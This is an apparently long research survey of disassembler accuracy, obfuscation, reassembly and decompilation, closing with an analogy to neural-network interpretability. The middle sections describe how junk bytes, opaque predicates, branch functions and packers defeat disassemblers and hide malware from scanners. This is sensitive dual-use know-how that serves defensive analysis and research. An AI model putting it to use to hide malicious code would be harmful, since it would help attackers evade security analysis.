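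All eight tools failed, but a single error in one program was enough to count as a failure. Most of the tools were sound on most of the programs. On the paths DSV followed, objdump, angr, BAP and IDA Pro usually decoded every instruction they recovered correctly, while the share for Ghidra and Dyninst fell to around 97.5% on some programs. DSV does not follow every path, and it skips, for instance, some functions that a program passes to an outside library to call later. Its results are examples of what can go wrong and give only a rough idea of how often errors occur.

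### Listings compared with running programs

Wijayadi and colleagues used TraceBin to check five disassemblers on 40 programs from the SPEC 2006 and 2017 benchmarks. They compiled each program in several ways and counted an error whenever an executed instruction was missing from the listing or appeared as a different instruction. The table shows the results for stripped, heavily optimised programs (level O3).

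| Tool | GCC: programs with errors | GCC: total errors | Clang: programs with errors | Clang: total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| angr | 7 | 52 | 40 | 3,208 |
| Ghidra | 14 | 57,747 | 13 | 27,545 |
| IDA Pro | 18 | 40,853 | 40 | 25,133 |
| radare2 | 18 | 60,061 | 40 | 544,840 |

Objdump made no errors on these programs in any of the 12 compiler configurations tested. This agrees with the earlier finding that Linux compilers put very little data among the instructions. Objdump's listings could still contain errors, because about half of the source code never ran and data decoded as instructions would not have counted as an error.

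All four recursive tools made errors. In programs compiled with Clang, angr, IDA Pro and radare2 missed instructions in the procedure linkage table (PLT). Each PLT entry typically has three instructions (a jump, a push and another jump), and the tools missed the last two. This probably explains why all three had errors in every Clang program. Pang and colleagues could not have seen these errors, because their compiler records left out the PLT.

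Indirect jumps and calls caused by far the most control-flow errors, but some involved direct jumps. In the Xalan benchmark, Clang had emitted a jump to the next instruction. Radare2 decoded the jump, then skipped about 7,000 bytes. In the cactusADM benchmark, Ghidra wrongly classified a function as never returning and left out the code after a call to that function, although the trace showed that this code runs.

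Angr had the fewest errors overall, but no recursive tool was best on every program. On the perlbench benchmark, compiled with GCC without optimisation, radare2 made 13,869 errors and Ghidra made none. With heavy optimisation, Ghidra made 7,016 and radare2 made nine. On sjeng, another benchmark, angr made no errors and Ghidra made 1,331. On one Clang build of gobmk, Ghidra made none and angr made 60. Removing a program's symbols didn't always increase errors, and for one version of imagick, Ghidra's errors fell from 710 to 154.

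A tool's reputation isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. IDA Pro did not outperform the open-source tools in Wijayadi and colleagues' tests, although they had expected it to because it is a leading commercial product. It had recovered almost every instruction in many of Pang and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different versions of IDA Pro, different programs and different definitions of an error, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

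TraceBin also works on programs whose source is not public. Wijayadi and colleagues tested five such programs, including the file archiver rar and a disassembler for Nvidia's graphics processors. Objdump again made no errors. Ghidra made none on four, but 2,876 on the fifth, a tool for obfuscating C code. IDA Pro made only 12 errors on that program.

### What 99.9% means for one program

On a program with a million instructions, a disassembler with 99.9% precision and recall misses 1,000 real instructions and lists 1,000 false ones. That program size is realistic, since the version of GCC in the SPEC 2017 benchmarks has about 1.9 million instructions.

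A completely correct listing requires far greater accuracy. If a tool missed each instruction independently with a probability of one in a thousand, it would have practically no chance of finding every instruction in a program of a million. For an even chance, the probability of a miss would have to be about seven in ten million, an expected recall of 99.99993%. In practice, errors cluster, because a tool that overlooks a function misses all of that function's instructions at once. More programs are therefore disassembled perfectly than this calculation suggests, but the others have more errors.

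A tool's average recall doesn't show how its errors are distributed across programs. If a tool finds 99.9% of the instructions in each of 100 programs, every listing has gaps. If it finds all the instructions in 99 programs and 90% in the last, the average is still 99.9%, but only one listing is incomplete.

Objdump's results on Linux are closer to the second case. A listing of a million instructions would contain about 600 false ones at objdump's average precision of 99.94%, and about 152,000 at its lowest precision for O2.

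The choice of test programs also affects the average. Three quarters of the Linux binaries in *SoK* are versions of command-line utilities such as Coreutils, and each binary counts equally, so the average mainly describes utilities. Someone rewriting a database server or an encryption library would learn more from the results for similar programs, or from the lowest scores.

Some people reading a listing can tolerate errors because they may notice, for instance, that a function seems to end too early and correct it. An automatic tool usually uses the listing as is. McSema, for example, translates programs into LLVM's intermediate language and depends on IDA Pro to find the instructions and control flow, so IDA Pro's omissions can carry over into the translated program. If a listing misidentifies data as an instruction and a rewriting tool changes it, the tool may corrupt data that the program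 needs.

For some security tools, developers can choose which kind of error to risk. Andriesse describes two such tools that he helped to develop. PathArmor, which stops a program from following forbidden paths, allows a path when its analysis is uncertain. This may give an attacker an extra path, but it avoids crashing the program by blocking a legitimate one. StackArmor separates pieces of data on the stack so that an overflow in one can't damage another. When its analysis can't determine whether two pieces are separate, it keeps them together, which weakens the protection but leaves the program working. Andriesse also recommends adding checks at individual calls and returns, where possible, instead of relying on function boundaries, because tools recover instructions more reliably than functions.

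A tool that translates a program to run on another processor can't leave out uncertain code in this way, but its user can at least check the listing of that program against execution traces. Running rar with one set of options executed only about 3,800 different instructions, and Wijayadi and colleagues raised this to 22,000 by combining runs with different options. They found 172 errors in angr's listing of rar and 105 in IDA Pro's. This method can't find errors in code that none of the runs reached.

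## Programs written to mislead disassemblers

The error rates in the previous section come from programs that ordinary compilers produced. These compilers put real code after most calls, start many functions with the same few instructions, and usually check an index before using it in a jump table. The instruction set requires none of this, but disassemblers rely on it. Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues (2004), in *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries*, point out that someone can remove these regularities without changing what a program does. This is one form of obfuscation, which makes a program harder to understand while preserving its behaviour.

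Companies obfuscate software to protect trade secrets and licence checks, and malware authors do it to hide from virus scanners. The undecidability theorem implies that every disassembler fails on some program. Ordinary compilers aren't designed to produce such programs, but malware authors have a reason to write them. Wijayadi and colleagues left malware out of their tests partly because its authors can make disassembly arbitrarily difficult.

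### Junk bytes and one-way branches

The simplest trick is to insert a byte that the program jumps over, as in the earlier linear sweep example. Linn and Debray's tool inserted such junk bytes after jumps and returns, where execution never continues. The junk has to be the beginning of an instruction, so that the disassembler completes it with bytes from the real code. On x86, a misaligned disassembler usually realigns within a few instructions, so the tool tried different numbers of bytes from a six-byte instruction and kept the number that delayed realignment longest.

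With this trick alone, linear sweep missed about 15% of the instructions. The tool then created more places for junk by rewriting conditional jumps. For example, it replaced "jump to A if equal" with "skip the next instruction if not equal", followed by an unconditional jump to A, and junk could go right after that unconditional jump. This cut the average distance between possible insertion points from about 30 instructions to 12 and raised the share of missed instructions to about 37%.

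Recursive descent ignores junk after an unconditional jump, but it can be misled by an opaque predicate, which *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes as a condition whose outcome is predetermined but hard for static analysis to work out. For example, the opening jump of the earlier eight-byte program, EB 01, can be replaced with 31 C0 74 01. The first two bytes set eax to zero, and the next two jump over the data byte E8 if the result was zero. The program always jumps, but recursive descent treats this like any other conditional jump and explores both paths. On the path that never runs, it starts at E8 and reads the same false call as linear sweep. That call overlaps two real instructions, so a tool that assigns each byte to only one instruction may keep the call and lose both of them.

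*Implementing a Disassembly Desynchronization Obfuscator*, by Härnqvist and Wilson, describes a tool that inserts conditions of this kind while GCC builds a program. Each condition overwrites a register, so the tool first has to find a register whose value the program no longer needs. It inserted 3,310 conditions into the image library libpng, which still passed all its tests. In Coreutils, 1,753 conditions caused 13 tests to fail, probably because the tool had misjudged which registers were free. The tests took about 8% longer to run on average.

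A disassembler could easily be programmed to recognise a register that has just been set to zero. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) examines a less obvious condition, whether *x*(*x* − 1) is even. It always is, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a language model since replaced by newer ones, recognised this but still misread the program's control flow as a loop. An obfuscator can also use much deeper facts, such as the earlier one about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which the disassembler would have to prove even though the person writing the condition only has to know them.

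### Hiding where jumps lead

An obfuscator can also turn direct jumps into computed ones. Linn and Debray replaced many jumps with calls to a single "branch function". This function looks up the caller's address in a table, adds the offset it finds there to its own return address, and returns. Execution continues at the original jump's target. A recursive disassembler treats the call as if it returned normally, so it decodes the junk bytes placed right after the call. It also lacks the direct jump that would have led it to the real code.

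Linn and Debray proposed fake jump tables but had not yet built them. A program would always use one particular entry, while a false bounds check would make the table appear to have many more, all leading to wrong addresses. Another technique, control-flow flattening, sends execution back to a central dispatcher after each block of code. The dispatcher selects the next block, so the jumps between blocks no longer show their original order.

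Making real instructions overlap was much less effective. Linn and Debray tried this older idea and found only 27 suitable places among the 360,152 instructions of the gcc benchmark. Disassemblers typically missed less than 1% of the instructions as a result.

An attacker who wants to hide only a little code may not need any of these techniques. Wijayadi and colleagues built test programs that exploit known errors in particular disassemblers to keep the instructions for a planted vulnerability out of the listing.

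### The first attack and the reply

In 2003, Linn and Debray tested junk bytes and branch functions on eight benchmark programs. They disassembled the programs with objdump, IDA Pro, and their own recursive disassembler, which they gave the boundaries of every function and jump table. The results show how much the tools of the time depended on regular code.

| Tool (2003) | Instructions missed | Functions with at least one error |
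|---|---|---|
| objdump | 39% | 99.8% |
| Linn and Debray's recursive disassembler | 25% | 74% |
| IDA Pro | 65% | 85% |

IDA Pro did worst because it decoded only where there was strong evidence of code, and much of the code was now reachable only through the branch function. The obfuscated programs ran 13% slower on average, and their code was about 15% larger.

Kruegel and colleagues replied a year later with a disassembler that no longer assumed that execution continues after a call. It works on one function at a time:

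1. Decode at every address in the function and collect all the jumps that stay inside it.
2. Follow these jumps to build a control-flow graph, which at first includes many false blocks.
3. Remove blocks that overlap code reachable from the function's start, and blocks that lead to two overlapping pieces of code.
4. Where blocks still overlap, prefer those that are better connected to the rest of the function.
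5. Fill the remaining gaps with the sequences of instructions that are most common in ordinary programs.

This method found 90.1% of the instructions in the same obfuscated programs, compared with 34.6% for IDA Pro. Kruegel and colleagues then added a step specific to Linn and Debray's tool. The branch function's result depended only on the caller's address and tables stored in the file, so they could simulate it for each call to find out how many junk bytes to skip. This raised the share to 96.9%. These percentages measure only recall, so they don't show how many false instructions the listings contained.

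Kruegel and colleagues concluded that an arms race between obfuscators and disassemblers usually favours the analyst, who can study a particular obfuscator and doesn't have to keep the program small and fast. But an obfuscator's developers can study a disassembler too. Kruegel and colleagues' 2004 method assumed that every conditional jump could go either way. This was true of Linn and Debray's programs because their tool did not insert opaque predicates, which are conditions that always give the same result. Härnqvist and Wilson's tool does insert them, and the assumption is false for each one.

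### Neural networks on obfuscated programs

Härnqvist and Wilson later helped develop desync-cc, an obfuscator that also uses opaque predicates and junk bytes. *Disa* reports tests on programs obfuscated with desync-cc, Obfuscator-LLVM and Tigress. The last two mainly complicate a program's logic, for example by flattening its control flow and replacing simple arithmetic with longer calculations. Obfuscator-LLVM made the code about six times as large and Tigress about 25 times, while desync-cc roughly doubled it.

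The table gives F1 scores for programs compiled at O2. BiRNN is an older and much smaller neural network than the others.

| Tool | Function starts: Obfuscator-LLVM | Function starts: desync-cc | Function starts: Tigress | Instructions: Obfuscator-LLVM | Instructions: desync-cc | Instructions: Tigress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disa | 88.0% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepDi | 95.6% | 83.1% | 75.7% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
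| XDA | 85.4% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| biRNN | 86.9% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| IDA Pro | 95.0% | 7.0% | 79.9% | 100.0% | 48.3% | 100.0% |
| Ghidra | 67.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% | 90.1% | 56.6% | 81.7% |

IDA Pro recovered the instructions almost perfectly except in the desync-cc programs. With Obfuscator-LLVM and Tigress, an ordinary compiler still produces the final machine code, which probably explains why the instruction boundaries stayed easy to find. Desync-cc is designed to obscure those boundaries. The neural networks, including Disa, which was trained only on unobfuscated programs, still found most of the instructions in the desync-cc programs.

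Function starts were harder to find. Across all optimisation levels, Disa's developers report F1 scores 9.1% higher than those of other deep-learning methods on desync-cc programs and 13.2% higher on Tigress programs. XDA and DeepDi sometimes mistook inserted junk for the start of a function. IDA Pro did better on the Tigress programs than the deep-learning methods other than Disa, so Disa's lead over it was slightly smaller, at about 12 percentage points. DeepDi and IDA Pro both beat Disa on Obfuscator-LLVM programs.

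Disa's advantage also depended on its training data. A version trained only on 64-bit Linux programs scored about 77% on the Tigress programs, which were for Windows. XDA scored about 78% after the same training.

The instruction scores may overstate the tools' precision. Disa's developers obtained the correct instructions by running the obfuscated programs, and they ignored any reported instruction that didn't overlap one that had run. False instructions in code that did not run therefore did not lower a tool's precision. The scores did not fall noticeably for programs in which more of the code had run, which suggests that the effect was small.

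Rule-based tools that do well on ordinary programs can fail completely on obfuscated ones. Xiao and colleagues report that both the original Ddisasm and the version with interval scheduling often fail on heavily obfuscated programs, where their fixed rules may conflict or not apply.

### Code that appears only at run time

All the techniques so far leave the real instructions somewhere in the file. A packer instead compresses or encrypts the code and adds a little ordinary code, called a stub, that restores the original in memory when the program starts. A static disassembler can read the stub, but the rest of the program looks like data, so even superset disassembly can't handle packed programs.

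Packing alone doesn't show that a program is malicious. A study cited in *PackHero* (2025) found known packers on 54% of benign programs and 58% of malware samples.

*Disa* reports tests on small cryptographic programs protected with two commercial tools, VMProtect and Themida. In the VMProtect programs, over half of the instructions that ran were in a section whose contents static disassemblers could not read. For Themida, the share was over 98%, and IDA Pro's score of 100% applied only to the rest. In the readable section of the VMProtect programs, IDA Pro found only 26% of the instructions, while Disa and XDA each found about 83%.

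A protected program restores its own code when it runs, so an execution trace can capture instructions that are hidden from static tools. The trace also shows where each computed jump went during that run and contains no junk bytes.

A trace misses code that didn't run, and it can't identify opaque predicates with certainty. A branch that goes the same way a thousand times may have a fixed outcome, or it may go the other way when a rare error occurs. Some malware also checks whether it is running in an analysis environment and, if so, hides its harmful behaviour, so the trace records only harmless code.

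None of these techniques changes how the processor decodes an instruction. In the tests for *Disa*, IDA Pro found function starts in ordinary 64-bit Linux programs with 99.3% precision and 82.0% recall, an F1 score of about 90%. On 64-bit Linux programs built with desync-cc, its F1 score was between 7% and 33%, depending on the optimisation level. Both sets of programs included SPEC benchmarks and used the same documented instruction set. The extra errors came from the way desync-cc built the programs.

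## What a correct list of instructions still leaves out

People usually disassemble a program so that they can change it or understand it. Both require more information than a listing provides, even if the disassembler has recovered every instruction and labelled everything else as data.

### A number or an address

An example instruction in *SoK*, with the bytes 48 C7 C7 E2 E0 40 00, puts the constant 0x40E0E2 into the register rdi. The constant could be a number of bytes to allocate (4,251,874 in decimal), but it is also the address of the program's main function. To tell which, a tool has to look at how the program uses the value. Here the next instruction calls `__libc_start_main`, a library function that takes the address of main as its first argument. Linux programs pass the first argument in rdi, so the constant is an address. If the program called the memory-allocation function malloc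 instead, the same instruction would load a size.

The difference matters once code moves. Suppose someone inserts 16 bytes of new instructions just before main, which moves main to 0x40E0F2. A tool that wrongly treats the constant as an ordinary number leaves it unchanged, so the program jumps to the inserted instructions instead of main. A tool that wrongly treats an ordinary number as an address adds 16 to it. This would do no harm if the number were a size passed to malloc, which would only allocate 16 extra bytes, but changing a constant in an encryption routine would make the result wrong.

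Symbolization avoids both errors by replacing each true address with a label, such as `main`, and leaving other numbers unchanged. An assembler can then fill in the new addresses after an edit. Researchers use the term "reassembly" for the whole process of disassembling, labelling and assembling again.

Pang and colleagues measured symbolization on the same programs as instruction recovery, excluding jump tables, direct jumps and direct calls. On average, the open-source tools found 98.35% of the references and the commercial tools found 88.63%, although the commercial tools had been better at finding instructions. IDA Pro found about 95%, while Binary Ninja found 78% to 85%, depending on the compiler settings. The open-source tools try every constant and every suitably sized piece of data as a possible address, while the commercial tools are more selective. McSema starts from IDA Pro's results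 and adds an exhaustive search, which raised the share of references found from 95% to 98%.

Trying everything caused surprisingly few false matches, with an average precision of 99.92% for the open-source tools. Pang and colleagues attribute this partly to the test programs containing little data. Many tools had their lowest precision on the MySQL database server, which contains a lot of data.

A single rule can still cause many errors. Compilers normally store an eight-byte address at a location divisible by eight, but angr also searched for addresses at all other locations. The test programs had only about 600 addresses there, and the wider search produced more than 50,000 false positives, nearly 60% of angr's total. Ghidra accepted a table of addresses only if it had at least two entries, and this rule accounted for 97% of the references it missed.

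A recall of 98.35% is too low for reassembly. In a program with 10,000 references, it would leave 165 old addresses uncorrected after a move, and any one of them could crash the program.

### Which object an address belongs to

Many current programs are position-independent executables, which the operating system can load at any address. The loader has to correct the absolute addresses stored in such a program, so the file lists their locations, even after stripping. A tool can read this list instead of guessing where the addresses are. *Reassembly is Hard* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that this does not make reliable reassembly possible without recovering the full control-flow graph, contrary to what some researchers had believed.

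A correct list of instructions doesn't include the entries of jump tables, which are often differences between two addresses. A tool may also identify a value as an address without determining which object it belongs to. In one example, a program prints a 16-byte text one character at a time. The text starts at 0x201030, and the loop stops when its pointer reaches 0x201040, the first byte after the text. The compiler's assembly code gives this end point as `msg+16`, but the finished file contains only a number that leads to 0x201040. A separate region for other variables begins at the same address. If a tool attaches the end point to that region, the program works until someone moves the two regions apart, and then the loop stops in the wrong place.

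A pointer used to access data can even hold an address inside code. Kim and colleagues showed in their 2025 work on SURI that an instruction in the zeusmp benchmark loads the address 0x11458, which falls in the middle of a function. The compiler had subtracted 142,600 from the address of a variable at 0x34160, and the program later adds an index that brings the pointer back to the variable's memory. The program never uses this pointer to run code at 0x11458. A tool that moved the address along with the surrounding code would make the program read the wrong data.

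For the 2023 study, Kim and colleagues compiled each of 153 programs in 96 ways, producing 14,688 binaries. They kept the compiler's own assembly code, ran three reassemblers on the binaries and compared the labels in the tools' output with the compiler's, line by line. About 6% of the compiler's address expressions combined a label with an offset or a second label, and 97.4% of the binaries contained at least one such expression. The tools recovered only 34.6% of these expressions correctly. They rarely got a whole program right, as the table shows. The totals in the table differ because each tool supports different kinds of programs.

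| Tool | Programs reassembled | Programs without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ramblr | 6,921 | 200 (2.9%) |
| RetroWrite | 3,648 | 110 (3.0%) |
| Ddisasm | 14,575 | 221 (1.5%) |

This test is strict because it counts a label as wrong even if the label currently gives the right address. Such a label does damage only if the distance between two objects later changes. Kim and colleagues estimate that keeping all data at its old addresses would remove at least 43% of the errors. They also didn't check whether the programs could reach the faulty instructions. Many of these programs would therefore still run. In the 2025 tests, Ddisasm's versions of the SPEC benchmarks passed 82% to 87% of their tests, which is much better than 1.5% but not good enough for software that people depend on.

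### Editing a copy

SURI, the rewriting tool that deliberately overestimates jump tables, mostly avoids having to decide which object an address belongs to. It leaves the original code and data in place and adds a second, editable copy of the code. Addresses in the copy still point to the original sections, so the odd pointer in zeusmp keeps the value 0x11458 and the index still leads to the right variable.

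Computed calls still have to reach the copied code, so SURI checks whether an address points to a landing pad, the endbr64 instruction that marks permitted targets of indirect calls. If it does, SURI redirects the address to the copy. The original code remains readable but is no longer executable.

The rewritten SPEC programs all passed their tests and ran 0.2% slower on average, while MULTIVERSE had slowed its benchmark programs by 60%. SURI avoids most of MULTIVERSE's table lookups because it determines nearly all addresses before the program runs. It had to add a run-time check for about 1.9% of jump tables, where its analysis had found more than one possible starting address.

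SURI works only on position-independent 64-bit x86 programs with landing pads, and its developers excluded handwritten assembly. Kim and colleagues don't claim it is sound. A temporary pointer like the one in zeusmp could happen to point to the four bytes that encode endbr64, and SURI would then redirect an address it should have left alone. They consider this extremely unlikely, and all of the roughly 8.9 million code pointers SURI identified in the test programs were correct.

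### How much information would settle these questions

The compiler and linker have the information that these tools try to reconstruct. Engel and colleagues call a program that includes this information an ELLF file, short for Executable, Linkable, and Liftable Format. They used this format in their experiment with 198 C and C++ programs, and it records the information in five parts.

| Part | Contents | What it allows |
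|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Where each instruction starts | A correct listing |
| Pointers | Which values are addresses or differences between addresses | Moving whole sections |
| Code blocks | Where functions start and end, and where blocks begin | Inserting instructions anywhere |
| Stack | Where each function's local variables begin | Checking or rearranging local variables |
| Data | Where each global object begins and how long it is | Checking or rearranging global objects |

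A perfect disassembler would supply only the first part. The other four settle which numbers are addresses and which object each address belongs to.

The complete record takes about 17% of the space of DWARF debugging information. The programs totaled 22 MiB without either, 28 MiB with the record, and 57 MiB with DWARF. DWARF is so much larger partly because it connects the machine code to lines of source code and includes names and full types. Engel and colleagues save space by storing the start of each unbroken run of instructions and its instruction count, since a decoder can find the rest.

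The 17% figure is rough because it comes from one compiler and mostly small programs. Someone might also find a more compact encoding. Collecting the record increased compilation time by 57% but didn't slow the finished programs.

Even a build record requires some care. A C programmer can write `volatile int *dst = 0x6000` to declare a pointer to a fixed address, as programs that control hardware often do. The value is a pointer in the source, but it must stay 0x6000 when the rest of the program moves, so the record must not mark it as an address to update. Engel and colleagues also found that the build process doesn't always show which entries belong together in some unusual lookup tables.

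The ELLF format deliberately omits names and all type information except sizes, because a tool can rewrite a program without them. Engel and colleagues argue informally that recovering source code from an ELLF file would not be much easier than recovering it from a stripped binary.

### Variables and types

Losing the boundaries between variables makes some errors hard to detect. Kim and colleagues used SURI to add memory checks to 16,338 small test programs, nearly all of which contained a deliberate memory error. The checks caught the error in 10,233 programs. AddressSanitizer, which adds similar checks when a program is compiled from source, caught it in 13,378. Neither gave a false alarm. One reason for the gap is that SURI's checker skipped global variables, because it could not determine where one ended and the next began.

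Types are harder to recover because several source programs can compile to the same bytes. In *Superset Decompilation*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this to several steps in compilation. A compiler may keep different variables in the same register or stack slot at different times. It also turns loops and if-statements into jumps.

In their example, a function receives a pointer `p` to a structure with two whole numbers, x and y. It returns y + 1 if x is positive and y − 1 otherwise. The machine code reads one four-byte number at the pointer's address and another four bytes later. A function that read the first two elements of an array could compile to the same instructions, so the programmer may have written either `p->y` or `p[1]`.

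Other details can be recovered from elsewhere in the program. For example, the instruction that loads x doesn't show whether x can be negative, but the program later compares x with zero and uses a jump meant for signed numbers, which shows that it can.

A decompiler, which turns machine code back into source code, has to make many such choices, and they affect one another. Liu and colleagues' decompiler, Manifold, therefore keeps competing versions of many statements and types. For each function, a solver then chooses a combination that fits together under the rules of C.

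Liu and colleagues tested Manifold on 101 stripped programs from Coreutils. Its C code compiled for 93% of them, while none of the output from Ghidra, angr, RetDec or IDA Pro's decompiler Hex-Rays compiled. Manifold's success depended on choosing candidates for all the statements together, since nothing compiled when they kept the same candidates but improved one statement at a time. Its advantage was smaller on other collections, and on one set of 1,000 Linux programs, RetDec's output compiled slightly more often than Manifold's (30% against 27%).

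Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The programs rebuilt from Manifold's output passed only 7% of the Coreutils tests, which Liu and colleagues expect to improve by adding rules. By contrast, all but one of the programs that Engel and colleagues reassembled passed. Engel and colleagues had a build record, and their task was easier because reassembly keeps the original instructions instead of expressing them in C.

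### Names, and how to check a guess

*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) shows what a function looks like without its names. The original, `hash_find`, looks for an item in a hash table. It calls `hash_find_index`, returns a null pointer if the result is −1, and otherwise fetches the entry with `gap_get`. After compilation and decompilation, the function becomes `func5`, which calls `func4`, compares the result with −1, and may then call `func1` with a value stored eight bytes into its first argument. All the operations are still there, but a reader can no longer easily tell what they are for.

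Neural decompilers, which are machine-learning models, can predict plausible names and types, but they can also change what the code does. Dramko and colleagues' tool, Faultless, looks for such changes by comparing the model's version with an ordinary decompiler's output, which is harder to read but more reliable.

Faultless works through both functions using symbols in place of particular inputs. It then uses a solver to try to prove that the functions return the same value, leave the same contents in any memory the caller can reach, and make equivalent calls under the same conditions. For a loop, it assumes that the values in the two versions match at the start of a pass and tries to prove that they still match at the end.

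No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so the equivalence checker Faultless returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". Dramko and colleagues tested it on real functions paired with their decompiled versions, which should be equivalent. Faultless proved equivalence for 51.4% of the unoptimised pairs and 43% to 45% of the optimised ones, and it crashed on about a fifth of the pairs.

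A positive result from Faultless is much more informative than a failure. In a second experiment, Faultless classified 531 of a neural decompiler's predictions as equivalent to the original source code, and unit tests contradicted six of these results, one of them because the test was faulty. Dramko and colleagues examined 30 of the failures from the first experiment by hand and found that 17 had mundane causes, such as bugs in Faultless or in the data. In four others, Faultless correctly rejected the pair because the ordinary decompiler had made a mistake.

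The proof does not check whether a function's name describes what it does. Faultless requires a model to rename functions consistently, but a model could rename `hash_find` to `sort_list` everywhere and still pass. A proof of equivalence also cannot recover the programmer's purpose. If a loop stops one element before the end of a list, the instructions show where it stops, but not whether the programmer intended that or made a mistake. An analyst may need documentation or knowledge of the subject to find out.

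### Rebuilding the source code of games

Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, for example to run a game on other machines. *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes this as work that used to take many specialists years. By October 2026, AI had made it fast. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media that AI was "trivially" doing what had been "a brutally difficult, time consuming task".

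The change disrupted the groups that had done the work by hand. That month decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects' progress, announced that it would close. Its operator, Luke Street, blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who made their own copies of existing projects (Adam, 2026, *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*). The headline of VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaint that AI had "broken the community aspect". In November, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reported that some decompilation communities had given up altogether.

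This work suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original game. In the strictest check, an agent writes C code for one function, compiles it with the compiler and settings the game's developer used, and compares the resulting bytes with those in the game. Any difference shows the agent where to revise its code. The agent can repeat this process many times without a person judging each attempt.

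If every byte of the two versions of the program matches, they behave identically, and nobody needs the kind of proof that Faultless attempts. Because the check accepts only identical programs, it avoids the undecidable question of whether two different programs behave alike, but it also rejects correct source code that compiles to different bytes. It also depends on finding the right compiler.

A match doesn't show that the agent has recovered the developer's original source code. The versions with `p->y` and `p[1]` can both match, and ordinary variable names don't affect the instructions. An agent can therefore reproduce a game exactly while misunderstanding what parts of it are for.

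## What this implies for a complete feature basis in neural networks

A trained neural network resembles a stripped binary in that it works, but nobody has a readable account of how. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. The network combines its input with these weights in a series of layers, and the intermediate results are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the network has learned. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens this to turning a complicated binary into readable source code.

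Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, developed the comparison in 2022 and matched the parts as follows.

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah used the comparison to explain how anyone could understand a network that accepts far too many inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but people can understand them because the code is much shorter than a list of every input and its result. To read the code, though, they have to know what its variables stand for. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects a later one, which means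 little until someone knows what both activations represent. Olah therefore thought finding interpretable units was arguably the central task.

### How researchers learn a feature basis

The simplest unit to study is a neuron, whose activation is a single number. Some neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons.

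Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Feature B alone, at strength 2, produces activations of −1 and 1.74, which look like two separate signals.

In a real network, researchers don't know the directions in advance. Sparse dictionary methods learn them from a large sample of activations, approximating each activation vector *x* as

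*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *a*ᵢ is its strength. The method also learns *b*, *c*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ. Training brings the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A person or a language model then labels each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

A complete feature basis would include every property the network represents. Researchers would have trouble confirming that a basis was complete, because no manual lists a network's features.

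### The bounding argument

The evidence from disassembly suggests a limit on how much a complete basis could help:

1. The instruction set gives a disassembler a complete and exact vocabulary.
2. Much of the work remains. Tools still miss instructions and the targets of computed jumps, and even a perfect listing lacks names and purposes.
3. Apart from vocabulary, networks are no easier to reverse-engineer than binaries.
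4. A complete feature basis would therefore leave at least as much work in networks as the instruction set leaves in binaries.

This argument gives a minimum for the work that would remain after finding a complete feature basis. The basis would still be useful, since nobody could disassemble much without an instruction set.

One objection is that a feature basis would provide more than an instruction set does. The closest counterpart to the instruction set is the architecture, which specifies exactly what the network does with each weight, and researchers who have the weights normally know it already. Olah's table pairs features with variables, so a complete, labelled basis would be more like a list of a program's variables with a good name for each. Engel and colleagues' build record made reassembly almost routine even though it left out names.

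This objection lowers the bound but doesn't remove it. People who read well-named source code still need time to learn how a large program works, and they can misunderstand it. A fair comparison would therefore be with understanding such a program, which takes considerably less effort than reverse-engineering a stripped binary.

The argument also needs its third premise, which is easier to test one difficulty at a time.

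| Question | Binary | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the instructions? | The file doesn't record this | The file labels each block of weights |
| What runs next? | It can depend on computed jumps | The layers run in a known order |
| What happened on this input? | A trace shows the code that ran | A recording shows every activation |
| What conventions shaped it? | Compilers' habits are well known | Researchers have to discover them |
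| Is there an original to recover? | Usually source code | No |
| What can researchers score an answer against? | Compiler records | Mostly indirect tests |

### Where networks are easier

A file of weights normally gives the name and shape of each block of numbers, and the architecture determines how the network uses each block. Nobody therefore has to separate code from data, find where functions start or decide which numbers are addresses. Most studies of disassemblers measure errors in these tasks, so their error rates don't carry over to networks.

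The undecidability proof doesn't apply either, at least to a single pass through an ordinary network. Such a pass takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes, and running it gives the output for any input. A language model that writes a long text repeats the pass for each new token, but always uses the same layers in the same order.

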